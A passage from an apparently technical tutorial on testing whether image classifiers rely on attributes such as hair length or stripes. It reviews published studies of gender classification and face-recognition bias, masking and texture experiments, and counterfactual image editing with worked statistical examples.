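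The adjusted difference also needs an interval. If the scores within each cell of the table have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval around 0.02 runs from about −0.003 to 0.043, so the data are compatible with no effect. This interval is too narrow if the collection has several photographs of each person, because photographs of the same person tend to get similar scores. CelebA has about 20 per person. Resampling people instead of photographs accounts for this. Each resample draws people at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original collection, and the adjustment is then redone. After 1,000 resamples, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the labels contain errors, the correction for them has to be made separately within each stratum.

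### Combinations that hardly exist

Adjustment requires images with and without the attribute in every stratum, but there are practically no photographs of zebras without stripes, and few collections have many images of long-haired men.

With stripes, the problem has no statistical solution. In the earlier worked example, the scores of striped zebras and plain horses differed by 0.93, and a regression would have to divide that gap between a term for stripes and a term for the animal. It would fit the photographs equally well whether it attributed all of the gap to stripes, none of it, or 0.54, which was the true effect. Some statistical software drops one of the terms with little warning, and a tester who overlooks this may report the estimate for the remaining term as a finding.

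*Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that is trained only on black dogs and white cats and will confidently label a white dog as a cat. If the test photographs also contain only black dogs and white cats, the classifier may make no mistakes, and nobody will notice the problem.

Long-haired men are rare, so the tester can only roughly estimate the classifier's accuracy on them. If a collection has 12 of them and the classifier is right about 9, its accuracy is 75%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 91%. A regression may give a narrower interval, but only by assuming that hair length affects scores the same way for men and women, which is one of the things being tested. It is better to count the images in every cell before running the classifier, look for more where there are too few, and give no estimate for cells that remain nearly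 empty.

One can also build a test set with the same number of photographs for every combination of attributes, as *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) does for hair colour and gender in CelebA. The rarest combination limits the size of such a set. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) uses balanced groups to find out which of two attributes a classifier learns more readily. Its training images have either both attributes or neither, so the classifier could use either one to get the right answer. The test images include all four combinations, so the two attributes no longer always occur together.

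Giving each group the same number of images doesn't balance the other attributes across groups. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, 2023) calls it "practically impossible" to equalise age, lighting and pose across demographic groups using existing photographs.

### Why accuracy is a poor substitute for the score

Many published comparisons report accuracy, often because a commercial service returns only a label. But reliance is a change in the score, which may not change the answer. Suppose long hair adds 0.10 to every woman's "woman" score, and the classifier answers "woman" when the score is above 0.5. In a group whose scores rise from 0.85 to 0.95, accuracy stays at 100%. In a group whose scores rise from 0.45 to 0.55, accuracy rises from zero to 100%, even though the classifier relies on hair equally in both groups. Similarly, in face recognition, *Demographic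 Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that a single threshold can produce different error rates for different demographic groups.

Opposite effects can cancel out in accuracy, as they can in an average score. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 95% of long-haired women and 85% of short-haired women, but 85% of long-haired men and 95% of short-haired men. On a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, its accuracy is 90% for both hair lengths.

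Splitting the results by gender helps to show whether the classifier treats long hair as evidence for "woman" or whether long hair just makes people harder to classify, for example by hiding the face. If it makes them harder to classify, accuracy should fall for women and men alike. Accuracy should rise for women and fall for men if the classifier uses long hair as evidence. It is best to report errors and scores side by side, as *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) does for a smile classifier.

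### IBM's gender classifier and short hair

Muthukumar et al. (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, made one of the early comparisons by hair length. Buolamwini and Gebru had found that three commercial gender classifiers made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on any other group, and Muthukumar et al. wanted to know why. They ran 1,204 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through the August 2018 version of IBM's Watson service. It correctly classified 82.5% of the dark-skinned women, 98.5% of the light-skinned women and over 99% of the men.

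Most of the dark-skinned women the classifier got wrong seemed to have short hair, so the researchers labelled every woman's hair as short or long. The table gives the accuracy they reported. The numbers of women and the intervals are calculated from their totals of 212 dark-skinned women, 72% of whom had short hair, and 296 light-skinned women, 46% of whom did.

| Women | Correct | Approximate number | 95% interval |
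|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin, short hair | 75% | 153 | 68–81% |
| Dark skin, long hair | 92% | 59 | 82–97% |
| Light skin, short hair | 90% | 136 | 84–94% |
| Light skin, long hair | 99.5% | 160 | 97–100% |

The difference in hair length accounts for less than a third of the accuracy gap between the skin groups, based on a stratified calculation that the paper doesn't make. Weighting the accuracy for each hair length by how common that length was in each group gives 79.8% for dark-skinned women and 95.1% for light-skinned women, a gap of 15.4 points. If 46% of the dark-skinned women had had short hair, as among the light-skinned women, their accuracy would have been 84.2% and the gap 11.0 points. If 72% of both groups had had short hair, the gap would have been 12.9 points.

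The classifier may still have relied on hair length. Within each skin group, short-haired women fared worse, by 17 points among dark-skinned women and 9.5 among light-skinned women. A classifier can respond strongly to hair length even if it explains little of the gap between two groups, because the gap also depends on how much the groups differ in hair length.

The paper's figures are not fully consistent. Muthukumar and colleagues count 33 misclassified dark-skinned women, 29 of them with short hair. That would make the accuracy for the 153 short-haired women 81%, not 75%, and reduce the difference between short and long hair from 17 percentage points to about 12. The discrepancy is larger for light-skinned women. An overall accuracy of 98.5% means four or five mistakes among 296 women, but 90% accuracy for the short-haired women alone would mean about 14. Both sets of figures show that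 short-haired women are misclassified more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The comparison also didn't adjust for age or make-up, either of which might be correlated with hair length. Every man in the collection had short hair, so the comparison couldn't test whether long hair made the classifier more likely to call a man a woman.

### The cropped photographs

Muthukumar and colleagues suspected that the classifier used hair length, but they knew of no good way to change only a person's hair, so they cropped the photographs to remove it. The Watson service could not be restricted to such crops, so they trained new classifiers on 20,000 CelebA images. The new classifiers used facial features extracted by either another IBM service or a ResNet-50 network. Balakrishnan and colleagues later tried to change only the hair in generated faces.

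The accuracy gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women persisted. With the IBM features, accuracy was 66.3% for dark-skinned women and 80.6% for light-skinned women. With the ResNet-50 features, it was 82.5% and 97.6%, or 75.4% and 95.5% with a different training setting. These gaps of 14 to 20 points show that a classifier can do worse on dark-skinned women even without using hair.

The researchers went further and suggested that hair information is unimportant. This doesn't follow for the Watson classifier, which they had not tested on the crops. A classifier that never sees hair has to use something else, so we can't infer from its errors what another classifier does when hair is visible. Splitting the cropped results by hair length would have helped. If accuracy were still lower for short-haired women with their hair cropped out, something else associated with short hair would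 have to explain at least part of the original difference.

The paper's test of skin colour shows that the average score can change little even when a sizeable share of errors is corrected. The researchers lightened the skin of the dark-skinned women in the photographs and compared Watson's scores before and after. The 95% interval for the average change was −0.013 to 0.015 with a simple change of brightness and −0.071 to −0.003 with a more realistic method. They concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. But the two methods also turned 5 and 9 wrong answers, respectively, into right ones. Those nine are over a quarter of the 33 women Watson had misclassified, though a small share of all 212. The paper doesn't report how many right answers became wrong, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown.

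Finally, they trained a simpler network on CelebA and searched each photograph for the smallest set of features that would still produce the same answer. For women, these were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned to detect make-up. This is a good reason to record make-up when repeating the comparison by hair length. The comparison needs repeating for any current product because the original results describe a service from 2018.

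### Hairstyle and the gender gap in face recognition

Face recognition programs score how similar the faces in two photographs are. They can fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match) or match photographs of two different people (a false match). Both errors tend to be more common for women. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) attributed this partly to hair covering more of women's faces and partly to women's faces differing less from one another.

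Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, suspected that women's faces seemed less varied than men's only because men's beards vary. Two men look less alike if only one has a beard, so a program is less likely to confuse them. In MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs, software detected facial hair in 90% of the pictures of African-American men and 70% of the pictures of white men, but in hardly any of the pictures of women.

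The researchers balanced the photographs by removing everyone who was bald or had facial hair, and then matching each photograph of a woman with the photograph of a man whose hair covered the most similar part of the image. They kept a pair if the area where hair appeared in both photographs was at least 80% of the area where it appeared in one or both. They measured the gender gap before and after matching as *d*′, the difference between women's and men's average scores divided by the scores' spread.

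With ArcFace, a widely used recognition program, the gap in scores for pairs of different African-American people fell from 0.509 to 0.129, and the gap for pairs showing the same person fell from 0.283 to 0.003. Across two programs and three sets of photographs, the gap shrank by 24–89% for pairs of different people and by 65–100% for pairs showing the same person.

However, matching reduced the 81,102 photographs of African-American people to 2,127 of each gender, and the 46,217 photographs of white people in MORPH to 684 of each. To check whether the smaller sample size explained the smaller gaps, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. They report that the gaps in the matched subsets were more than one standard deviation from the average gap in the random subsets. This standard is lenient, since about a third of random subsets would typically meet it, and one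 of their 12 comparisons still does not.

The evidence is strongest for pairs of different African-American people, where the balanced gap is at least 18 standard deviations below the random average for both programs. For pairs showing the same person, the balanced gap is only 0.8 to 2.3 standard deviations below that average, so the 98–100% reductions in the same-person gap are much less certain than they look.

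The labels were also less accurate for clean-shaven African-American men. In a check of 100 such men, the software correctly identified only 32 as clean-shaven, compared with 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men. It rarely missed facial hair, so the balanced set should contain few bearded men. But its errors excluded most clean-shaven African-American men, and those who remained may be unusual in other ways.

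Even if hairstyle explains the whole gap, this could be because hair hides parts of the face that the program needs, or because the program uses the hair itself to recognise people. The second explanation is plausible because people often have the same hair in all their photographs. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy in telling whether two photographs show the same person from hair-related labels alone. Balancing the test set can't separate the two explanations, because it changes which photographs are tested but not what the program uses.

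### A matched comparison with the opposite result

Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021), in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, also paired photographs of women and men, but found that the gap grew. They used celebrity photographs and a GAN, a network that generates images from lists of numbers. They found the numbers that would reproduce each photograph and paired women and men whose numbers were close, since such photographs tend to be similar in the person's age, pose and background. This gave them 500 photographs of each gender.

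Matching made the women and men more alike in age, race and smiling, but not in make-up, because the collection had almost no men who wore it. All three recognition programs still gave lower similarity scores to photographs of the same woman than to photographs of the same man, and the gap was larger than before matching.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Bhatta and colleagues used controlled photographs and balanced hair directly. The other result came from photographs of celebrities, who wear more make-up, and a woman who wears make-up in only one of two photographs is harder to recognise. A gap that remains after matching on some attributes may come from another attribute that the researchers did not match.

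Singh and colleagues also tried matching by propensity score, the predicted probability that a face belongs to a man. Their model predicted gender correctly for about 97% of the faces, which they took as a sign that it was suitable. But such high accuracy is possible only if women and men in the collection hardly overlap, and they could match only 1,210 of 30,000 photographs. With a result like this, a tester would need to check whether the matched people are still typical of the women or men in the collection.

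### Searching for attributes that close the gap

These studies chose a few attributes in advance. *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition* (Kurz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead started from all 40 non-demographic attributes in *MAAD-Face* and used a program to search for combinations that made the gap in error rates between women and men disappear. For example, the program could compare error rates using only photographs of people without grey hair or glasses.

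Many of the attributes, such as lipstick and heavy make-up, are strongly correlated, so the researchers first merged the most correlated ones step by step into clusters that the search could treat as single attributes. They stopped at 27 clusters because further merging left too few photographs of one gender or the other. Merging reduced the correlations, but they still averaged 0.21 between clusters and reached 0.67, so filtering on one cluster also changes how common others are.

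Of the 41 single filters that left enough photographs, only 11 made ArcFace fairer by the researchers' measure, which is 1 when women and men have equal error rates. Keeping only photographs without lipstick, heavy make-up, earrings and related attributes lowered the measure from 0.96 to 0.71, although this left only 0.2% of the same-person comparisons.

Combinations of filters did much better. The table shows how often each program failed to match two photographs of the same person, before and after applying the best combination found for that program.

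| Program | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 6.8% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| FaceNet | 33.3% | 42.7% | 40.9% | 41.0% |

ArcFace made fewer errors on the filtered photographs for both men and women. With FaceNet, an older program, the gap between them closed mainly because the error rate for men rose by 7.6 points, while the rate for women fell by only 1.7. The fairness score alone does not show this difference, so it is important to report each group's error rate as well as the gap.

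Kurz and colleagues conclude that the gender gap probably comes from attributes associated with gender, such as hairstyles, facial hair and accessories, and not from gender itself. This is harder to establish with a search than with a comparison planned in advance, because the filters were selected for producing a small gap, and some of the many possible combinations will do so by chance. The filters also change the sample. ArcFace's best combination excludes people with black, blond or grey hair, which probably alters the mix of ages and ethnic groups.

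The researchers tried each program's ten best combinations on the other program. All ten of ArcFace's combinations made FaceNet fairer, and eight of FaceNet's made ArcFace fairer, though neither program came as close to equal error rates as it did with its own combinations. This is some evidence that the filters capture more than chance, but both programs were trained on the same images and tested on the same photographs. A stronger check would choose the filters using half of the people and measure the gap in error rates on the other half. Testing hair length would also require new labels, because it is not among the 40 attributes.

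## Hiding or removing the attribute

A tester can hide the attribute in a picture, run the classifier again and compare the two scores. The rest of the picture stays the same, so the person's age or the grass behind the zebra can't explain the difference. Statistical adjustment can't rule out a confounder that nobody recorded, or make up for photographs that don't exist. However, something has to take the hidden attribute's place, and the classifier may react to that instead.

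### Removing whole objects

The simplest version removes an entire object. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, present a method called SPIRE and apply it to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with masks that mark each object's pixels. One example is a classifier that detects tennis rackets. In photographs showing both a racket and a person, they covered the people with grey boxes without touching the racket, and the classifier changed its answer 63% of the time.

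A grey box might change a classifier's answer whatever it covers, so this figure needs a comparison. Plumb and colleagues considered about 2,700 pairs of objects. On average, covering the second object changed the classifier's answer about the first in 10.0% of cases, and the rate reached 40% for only 29 pairs. In unedited photographs, the classifier recognized 86.6% of the rackets that appeared with a person and 41.2% of those that appeared without one. Photographs without people may differ in other ways, but they contain no grey boxes. The two tests have different weaknesses, so together they make a good case that the classifier relies on people to recognize rackets.

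The size of the effect is less certain. If every change was from "racket" to "no racket", the classifier detected only about 24% of the rackets once the people were covered, well below the 41.2% for real photographs without people. Perhaps the boxes themselves interfered with detection, or perhaps rackets are easier to see when nobody is holding them. A count of changed answers also doesn't show the direction of the change. SPIRE found that the same classifier's answer about ties depends on people, who usually appear with ties, and on cats, which rarely do. Recording whether the score rose or fell would distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

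SPIRE also detected reliance on objects that weren't correlated with the target in the training data. People appear in 54% of the COCO photographs that contain a toothbrush, the same as in the collection as a whole, yet covering them often changed whether the classifier reported a toothbrush. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues built training sets with strong correlations between the objects in each of 13 pairs, a strong positive correlation hardly affected the classifiers for five of the pairs. A tester therefore can't use correlations alone to decide which cues to remove.

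As in the gender classifier example, covering the whole person can't show which of their attributes matters. A classifier that relied only on a gripping hand could produce the same 63% as one that relied on faces. To tell them apart, a tester would have to cover the hand in one copy of each picture and the face in another. Plumb and colleagues leave changes to attributes such as colour to future work.

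### What each method leaves behind

Once a tester has a mask for the attribute, there are four common ways to handle the pixels inside it.

| Method | What the tester does | What can remain or appear |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Fills the region with one colour, usually grey | The region's outline, and a flat patch unlike anything in ordinary photographs |
| Noise | Adds random values to the pixels | Bold patterns, and the outline of the noisy region |
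| Inpainting | Has a program fill the region to match its surroundings | Visible seams, and sometimes the attribute itself |
| Filtering | Smooths the region or the whole picture | Strong edges if the filter is gentle, and little other detail if it is not |

The outline of the covered area is a serious problem when testing hair length. A grey patch in the shape of long hair still shows that the hair is long, so a classifier could still use hair length. The tester can prevent this by covering the same area in every photograph, such as everything from the jaw to the shoulders on both sides of the neck, whether or not it contains hair. Cropping to the face, as Muthukumar and colleagues did, has the same advantage.

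A patch of fixed shape also hides the neck and collar, but short-haired people can serve as a control for that. Suppose the patch lowers the average "woman" score from 0.92 to 0.80 for long-haired women and from 0.85 to 0.82 for short-haired women. The same patch hides the neck and collar in both groups, so about 0.03 of the 0.12 drop for long-haired women is not due to long hair. The remaining 0.09 is a reasonable estimate of what the hair contributed, as long as the patch itself lowers the score equally in both groups.

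Inpainting avoids the flat patch, but the program fills the gap with whatever usually appears there. That may be more hair beside a woman's face, and is likely to be more stripes in the middle of a zebra's coat. Someone, ideally the annotators who labelled the originals, has to check the filled pictures and discard those that still show the attribute. The next section covers programs that can follow an instruction such as "make the hair short", along with other generated edits.

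### Masks for individual attributes

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) describes RIVAL10, a dataset with masks for individual attributes as well as whole objects. RIVAL10 contains 26,484 photographs from ImageNet, the collection that most standard classifiers train on, sorted into ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Paid workers labelled every photograph for 18 attributes, including wheels, wings, horns, floppy ears, mane and patterned, and outlined each attribute they found.

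The dataset is less useful for zebras for two reasons. Its "equine" class combines zebras with sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses, so a classifier trained on the ten classes never has to distinguish them. The "patterned" attribute covers dots and patches as well as stripes, and its mask is the outline of the entire animal.

Moayeri and colleagues checked their annotators more carefully than most. Of 218 workers who took a 20-image test, 90 passed, and 39 went on to do the main labelling. On photographs with known answers, mixed in with the rest, 81% of the attributes they marked were really there, and they found 84% of those present. Other workers later drew the masks and could delete attributes that weren't there, but they didn't revisit the photographs where the first workers had marked nothing. So missed attributes are probably the more common error in the finished dataset.

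The masks are also imperfect. On the check images, the overlap between a worker's mask and the correct one averaged 74.5% of the area covered by either. If the two masks are the same size, about 15% of the attribute lies outside the worker's mask and stays visible when a tester covers the masked area.

Moayeri and colleagues used the dataset mainly to compare objects with backgrounds. They added random noise either to the object or to everything around it and measured the accuracy of many networks in both conditions. If *F* is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), *B* the accuracy with noise on the background, and *M* the average of the two, then

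relative foreground sensitivity = (*B* − *F*) / (2 × the smaller of *M* and 1 − *M*).

Suppose noise on the object reduces accuracy to 0.60, and noise on the background reduces it to 0.80. The average *M* is 0.70, the smaller of *M* and 1 − *M* is 0.30, and the result is 0.20/(2 × 0.30) = 0.33. The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with this average, 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60. Dividing by it makes networks comparable even if some lose much more accuracy to noise than others. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if noise on the object reduces accuracy more than noise on the background.

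The same value of 0.33 can come from accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99, where the noise had almost no effect, so a tester should report both accuracies alongside it. Moayeri and colleagues also define a single-image version that uses the probability of the correct class instead of accuracy, which is closer to defining reliance as a change in score. With an attribute mask, a tester could make the same comparison between the mane and an equal area elsewhere on the horse.

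Noise is a poor way to remove stripes because it is random from pixel to pixel, and a network can average over many pixels. The strongest noise in the study had a standard deviation of 210 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). After noise at this level is added and values are cut off at 0 and 255, a dark stripe of brightness 40 and a light stripe of brightness 200 still differ by about 70 in average brightness. If each stripe covers 240 pixels, the random error in its average is less than 10, so the stripes remain easy to distinguish.

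### Sensitivity compared with saliency maps

Relative foreground sensitivity varied a good deal between networks. ResNets trained to resist deliberately misleading images had the lowest values, so they depended more on the background than ordinary ResNets did. Sensitivity also varied by class. Noise around a ship impaired many networks more than noise on the ship, probably because they had learned to use water as a cue.

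Moayeri and colleagues then made saliency maps and measured how much the highlighted pixels overlapped with the object. The average overlap was similar for all the networks, including those that differed greatly in their sensitivity to noise. A tester with only the maps would have concluded that the networks use backgrounds about equally.

SPIRE's tennis example shows even more plainly how a saliency map can mislead. In one photograph, the map suggested that the classifier was not using the person, but the classifier missed the racket once the person was removed. When Plumb and colleagues removed the racket and left the person, the classifier still predicted a racket. Saliency maps are useful for choosing what to remove, but testing whether the classifier relies on it still requires removing it.

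### What happened when the attributes were removed

In an appendix, Moayeri and colleagues report an experiment in which they covered single attributes with grey. For most combinations of attribute and network, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It fell most, by about 3.5 points on average, in the ResNets from CLIP, a family of models that learn from pictures and their captions. The researchers suggest that the attributes people find informative aren't very important to the networks they tested.

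This result doesn't cover stripes. The researchers could test manes, but they left out seven of the 18 attributes, including "patterned" and "hairy", because these apply to the whole object and covering them would have hidden the entire animal.

Even for the attributes the researchers did remove, the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The ten classes are very different from one another, which they mention as a limitation. A horse without a mane still looks far more like a horse than like a frog or a truck, so its "equine" score could drop from 0.99 to 0.60 without any loss of accuracy. The grey patches also kept the shape of whatever they covered, so a wheel was still recognisable as a grey disc under the car.

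Another result from the same dataset seems to suggest the opposite. Moayeri and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each attribute, on the 18 attributes alone, without any pixels. It named the right class for 93.3% of the test images. The attributes are therefore usually enough to predict the class. For example, something with a beak and wings is a bird, and something metallic with wings is a plane.

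However, this is only a correlation in the data, so it doesn't show that an image network uses these attributes. If a network ignored manes completely, the linear classifier would still score 93.3%.

### Texture, and whether a filter removes stripes

Stripes have no mask of their own, so a tester might instead suppress texture throughout the picture. Geirhos and Michaelis tried this in 2018 by giving networks silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but the researchers pointed out that networks do badly on any picture very different from their training photographs. They therefore turned to complete pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the cat with elephant skin.

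The test used 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, which were common. After training on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, the same type of network chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture evidently came from the training images, not the network's design.

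The measured strength of the preference also depends on the test pictures. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports an experiment with the same pictures in which the textured background was painted white and then gradually restored. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of background texture. The 77.9% therefore partly reflects how much texture the pictures contained. The 16 categories also did not include zebras.

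In the experiments by Burgert and colleagues described earlier, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they filtered out texture and 28% after they shuffled tiles to break up local shape. They accepted an answer only if its score was above 0.5. Accepting the highest-scoring answer instead raises the 28% to 36%.

A bigger concern is that Burgert and colleagues removed much more of the shape than of the texture. In their measurements on 800 photographs, the filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the shuffling left all of the texture but only 18% of the shape. This imbalance may explain part of the difference between 80% and 28%. Gaussian blur, a stronger filter, leaves 35% of the texture but only 66% of the shape. They accept that it is impossible to remove one feature completely while keeping the other.

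The filter they chose is a particularly doubtful way to remove stripes. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, but neighbours of a very different colour count for little. This is how it smooths fur without blurring the edge of the animal. The weight of a neighbour is roughly

exp(−*d*² / (2 × 170²)),

where *d* is the difference in colour and 170 is the setting in the experiment. (Distance also matters in principle, but hardly at all within a window of 12 pixels.)

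Two hairs in a brown coat might have a *d* of 30, which gives a weight of 0.98, so the filter blends them. For a dark and a light stripe, with brightness 40 and 200, the weight depends on how the software measures *d*. If it adds up the differences in red, green and blue, as common software does, *d* is 480 and the weight is 0.02. A dark pixel at the edge of a stripe, with light pixels in half of its window, then rises from 40 to only about 43, so the stripes barely change. If the software compares overall brightness instead, *d* is 160, the weight is 0.64, and the same pixel rises to about 102. Narrow stripes would fade considerably. A tester should therefore measure the contrast of the stripes after filtering before drawing conclusions about zebras.

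The shuffling experiment is more informative here. Burgert and colleagues repeated it for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found unusually low reliance on local shape for some of them, including zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall. Most of these have a repetitive pattern. With a six-by-six grid, each tile of a standard picture is about 37 pixels wide, enough to contain several stripes. Zebras remain recognisable after shuffling, as would be expected if the network relies on stripes. But the tiles also keep their colours and the grassland, so this evidence is only suggestive.

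A more direct test would smooth the coat alone. The tester replaces each pixel inside the animal's outline with an average over a window wider than a pair of stripes, counting only pixels inside the outline. This produces a grey animal with a zebra's build and a sharp outline, in its original surroundings. The masks in RIVAL10 are enough for this if the classifier has a separate label for zebra.

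### Damage from unnatural pictures

If the score falls after a removal, the classifier may have relied on the attribute, or the removal may have lowered the score by making the picture look unnatural. Burgert and colleagues measured the second effect for their shuffled tiles, which meet at straight seams that ordinary photographs don't have. To do this, they copied narrow lines along the seams of each shuffled picture and laid them over the intact original.

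| Network and grid | Accuracy kept with seams only | Accuracy kept with shuffled tiles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling reduced accuracy more than the seams did in every case, so the researchers are right that seams alone don't explain their results. But with the finest grid, ResNet-50 lost 46% of its accuracy to the seams and 93% to the shuffling. About half of the apparent reliance on shape could be a reaction to the seams, although the seams also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent network, was much less sensitive to the seams.

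The same idea works for masking. To measure the effect of the grey patch itself, the tester puts one of the same size and shape on a part of the picture that shouldn't matter, which for a mane could be the horse's flank. SPIRE's average of 10.0% is a looser control, because it comes from objects of all sizes, and a tennis player is often larger than most of them. Repeating the test with a different filling, such as noise or inpainting, also helps. If the score falls by 0.30 with grey and by 0.05 with inpainting, the grey may be causing most of the drop, or the inpainting may have put the attribute back. The tester should be able to tell which by looking at the pictures.

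Covering part of an image can also disrupt how a network represents the parts left visible. Moayeri and colleagues covered entire backgrounds with grey, then trained a new final layer for each network on the altered pictures to adapt it to them. Only the transformers regained high accuracy. In the other networks, the grey background seems to have disturbed the activations that describe the object, even though the object's pixels hadn't changed.

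Training can also make a network less sensitive to patches. Some modern recipes blank out random rectangles in the training pictures, and a classifier trained this way may be less affected by a grey box than one trained without them. Any difference between the two on masked pictures would then partly reflect their training recipes. Plumb and colleagues describe another problem with repairing a classifier by training it on masked pictures. If every picture with a grey box contains a racket, the box becomes a cue for rackets. They avoided this by also covering rackets, so that boxes appeared equally often in pictures with and without one, and they measured the repair mainly on unedited photographs.

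### Cues that can replace each other

When removing an attribute leaves an unnatural picture, the classifier's reliance on that attribute looks stronger than it is. Redundant cues make reliance look weaker than it is, because a classifier that loses one cue can use another. In this invented example, a tester smooths away a zebra's stripes, scrambles its outline, or does both, and records the average "zebra" score.

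| | Outline intact | Outline scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes intact | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Stripes smoothed away | 0.93 | 0.10 |

Removing the stripes lowers the classifier's score by 0.02, and removing the outline lowers it by 0.01. Removing both lowers it by 0.85, far more than the 0.03 sum of the separate effects. The classifier therefore relies heavily on the stripes, but only when the outline is missing. Someone who tested only the separate removals would conclude that it uses neither.

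The tester should therefore report the effect of stripes both with the outline intact (0.02) and without it (0.84). The first figure is relevant to ordinary photographs of zebras, and the second matters if the animals are often half hidden behind bushes.

If a classifier needs both cues, removing either one lowers its score as much as removing both, so the drop from removing one cue doesn't measure that cue's share of the score.

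Joint removal alters more of the picture, so it needs its own control, such as plain horses. Smoothing their coats removes no stripes, so it should hardly lower the "horse" score, even when the outline is already scrambled. If it lowers the score a lot, the zebra's 0.10 may be due more to the smoothing than to the loss of stripes.

Redundancy probably explains some of the small effects in RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues removed one attribute at a time, and a horse without its mane still has its tail, ears and long snout. Their result shows that these networks can usually classify an image correctly without any single attribute, but not that they could do so without several.

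One can also keep a single cue and remove everything else. Geirhos and Michaelis gave ResNet-50 a close-up of elephant skin with no elephant, and it classified the picture as "Indian elephant" with a score of 81.4%, so texture alone was enough for that picture. Burgert and colleagues kept only shape, only texture or only colour in five collections of ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest with shape, lower with texture and close to guessing with colour. In their earlier test, ResNet-50 lost only 8% of its accuracy when colour alone was removed. The poor result with only colour suggests that this loss was small because colour is a weak cue, not because the other cues made up for it.

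Testing every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical, because eighteen attributes make 153 pairs and over 260,000 combinations. Removing all the suspected cues together is often a quicker way to begin. If the score hardly falls and the cues are visibly gone from the pictures, the classifier must be using something that isn't on the list. If the score falls sharply, and more than it does in control pictures with equally large changes, the tester can restore the cues one at a time to see which ones raise it again.

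## Editing images so that only the attribute changes

A test of hair length needs to compare a picture of a long-haired woman with one of the same woman with short hair. Covering her hair only hides it, but image editors based on neural networks can shorten it. The original and edited images form a counterfactual pair, two images meant to differ in only one attribute. Editing avoids the grey patches of masking and can supply combinations that are rare in photographs, such as long-haired men. However, the editors are trained on photographs, in which long hair tends to go with make-up and with being a woman, so lengthening the hair may change other attributes too.

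### From edited pairs to an effect

A test with counterfactual pairs has five steps.

1. Make a version of each picture with the attribute and a version without it, and pass both through the same editor. If only one has been edited, the classifier may react to traces of the editing.

2. Have people rate every image for the attribute, for likely side effects such as make-up or a beard, and for realism. They should not know the classifier's scores or which edit the tester intended.

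3. Drop the pairs in which the attribute did not visibly change or either picture looks fake. This decision has to rest on the ratings alone, because dropping pairs whose scores barely moved would exaggerate the effect.

4. Subtract the scores within each pair and average the differences.

5. Adjust the average for any side effects that people found.

For *n* pairs, the fourth step is

average effect = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(picture *i* with long hair) − *f*(picture *i* with short hair)].

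Using pairs requires fewer images because most of what makes one face score higher than another is the same within a pair and cancels out. Suppose the "woman" scores of different women have a standard deviation of 0.15, while the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is about ±0.01. Comparing two separate groups of photographs would require about 1,800 images in each group for the same precision.

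The adjustment can use a regression on the differences:

difference in score = *a* + *b* × (change in hair length) + *c* × (change in beard) + …

Suppose longer hair raises a man's "woman" score by 0.10 and a beard lowers it by 0.20, but the editor also adds a beard in 40% of the pairs. The average difference is 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.02, which suggests that the classifier barely relies on hair. Among the pairs without a new beard, the average is 0.10. If the editor added the same beard every time, no regression could separate the effect of hair from the effect of the beard.

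### Finding the direction for hair length

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) developed much of this approach for gender classifiers in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They generated realistic faces with StyleGAN2, a publicly available GAN, instead of editing photographs of real people. StyleGAN2 generates each face from a list of numbers. Small changes to these numbers produce small changes in the face, but nobody knows in advance which numbers control the hair.

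To find out, the researchers generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate them for hair length, gender, skin tone, age, facial hair, make-up and smiling. For each attribute *j*, they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the list of numbers, *z*:

predicted rating = *n*ⱼ · *z* + *b*ⱼ.

Here *n*ⱼ is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Moving *z* in the direction *n*ⱼ raises the predicted rating fastest. Earlier research had used a trained classifier to label the faces, but Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided this because a classifier that had learned to associate long hair with women would have passed that association on to the direction for hair.

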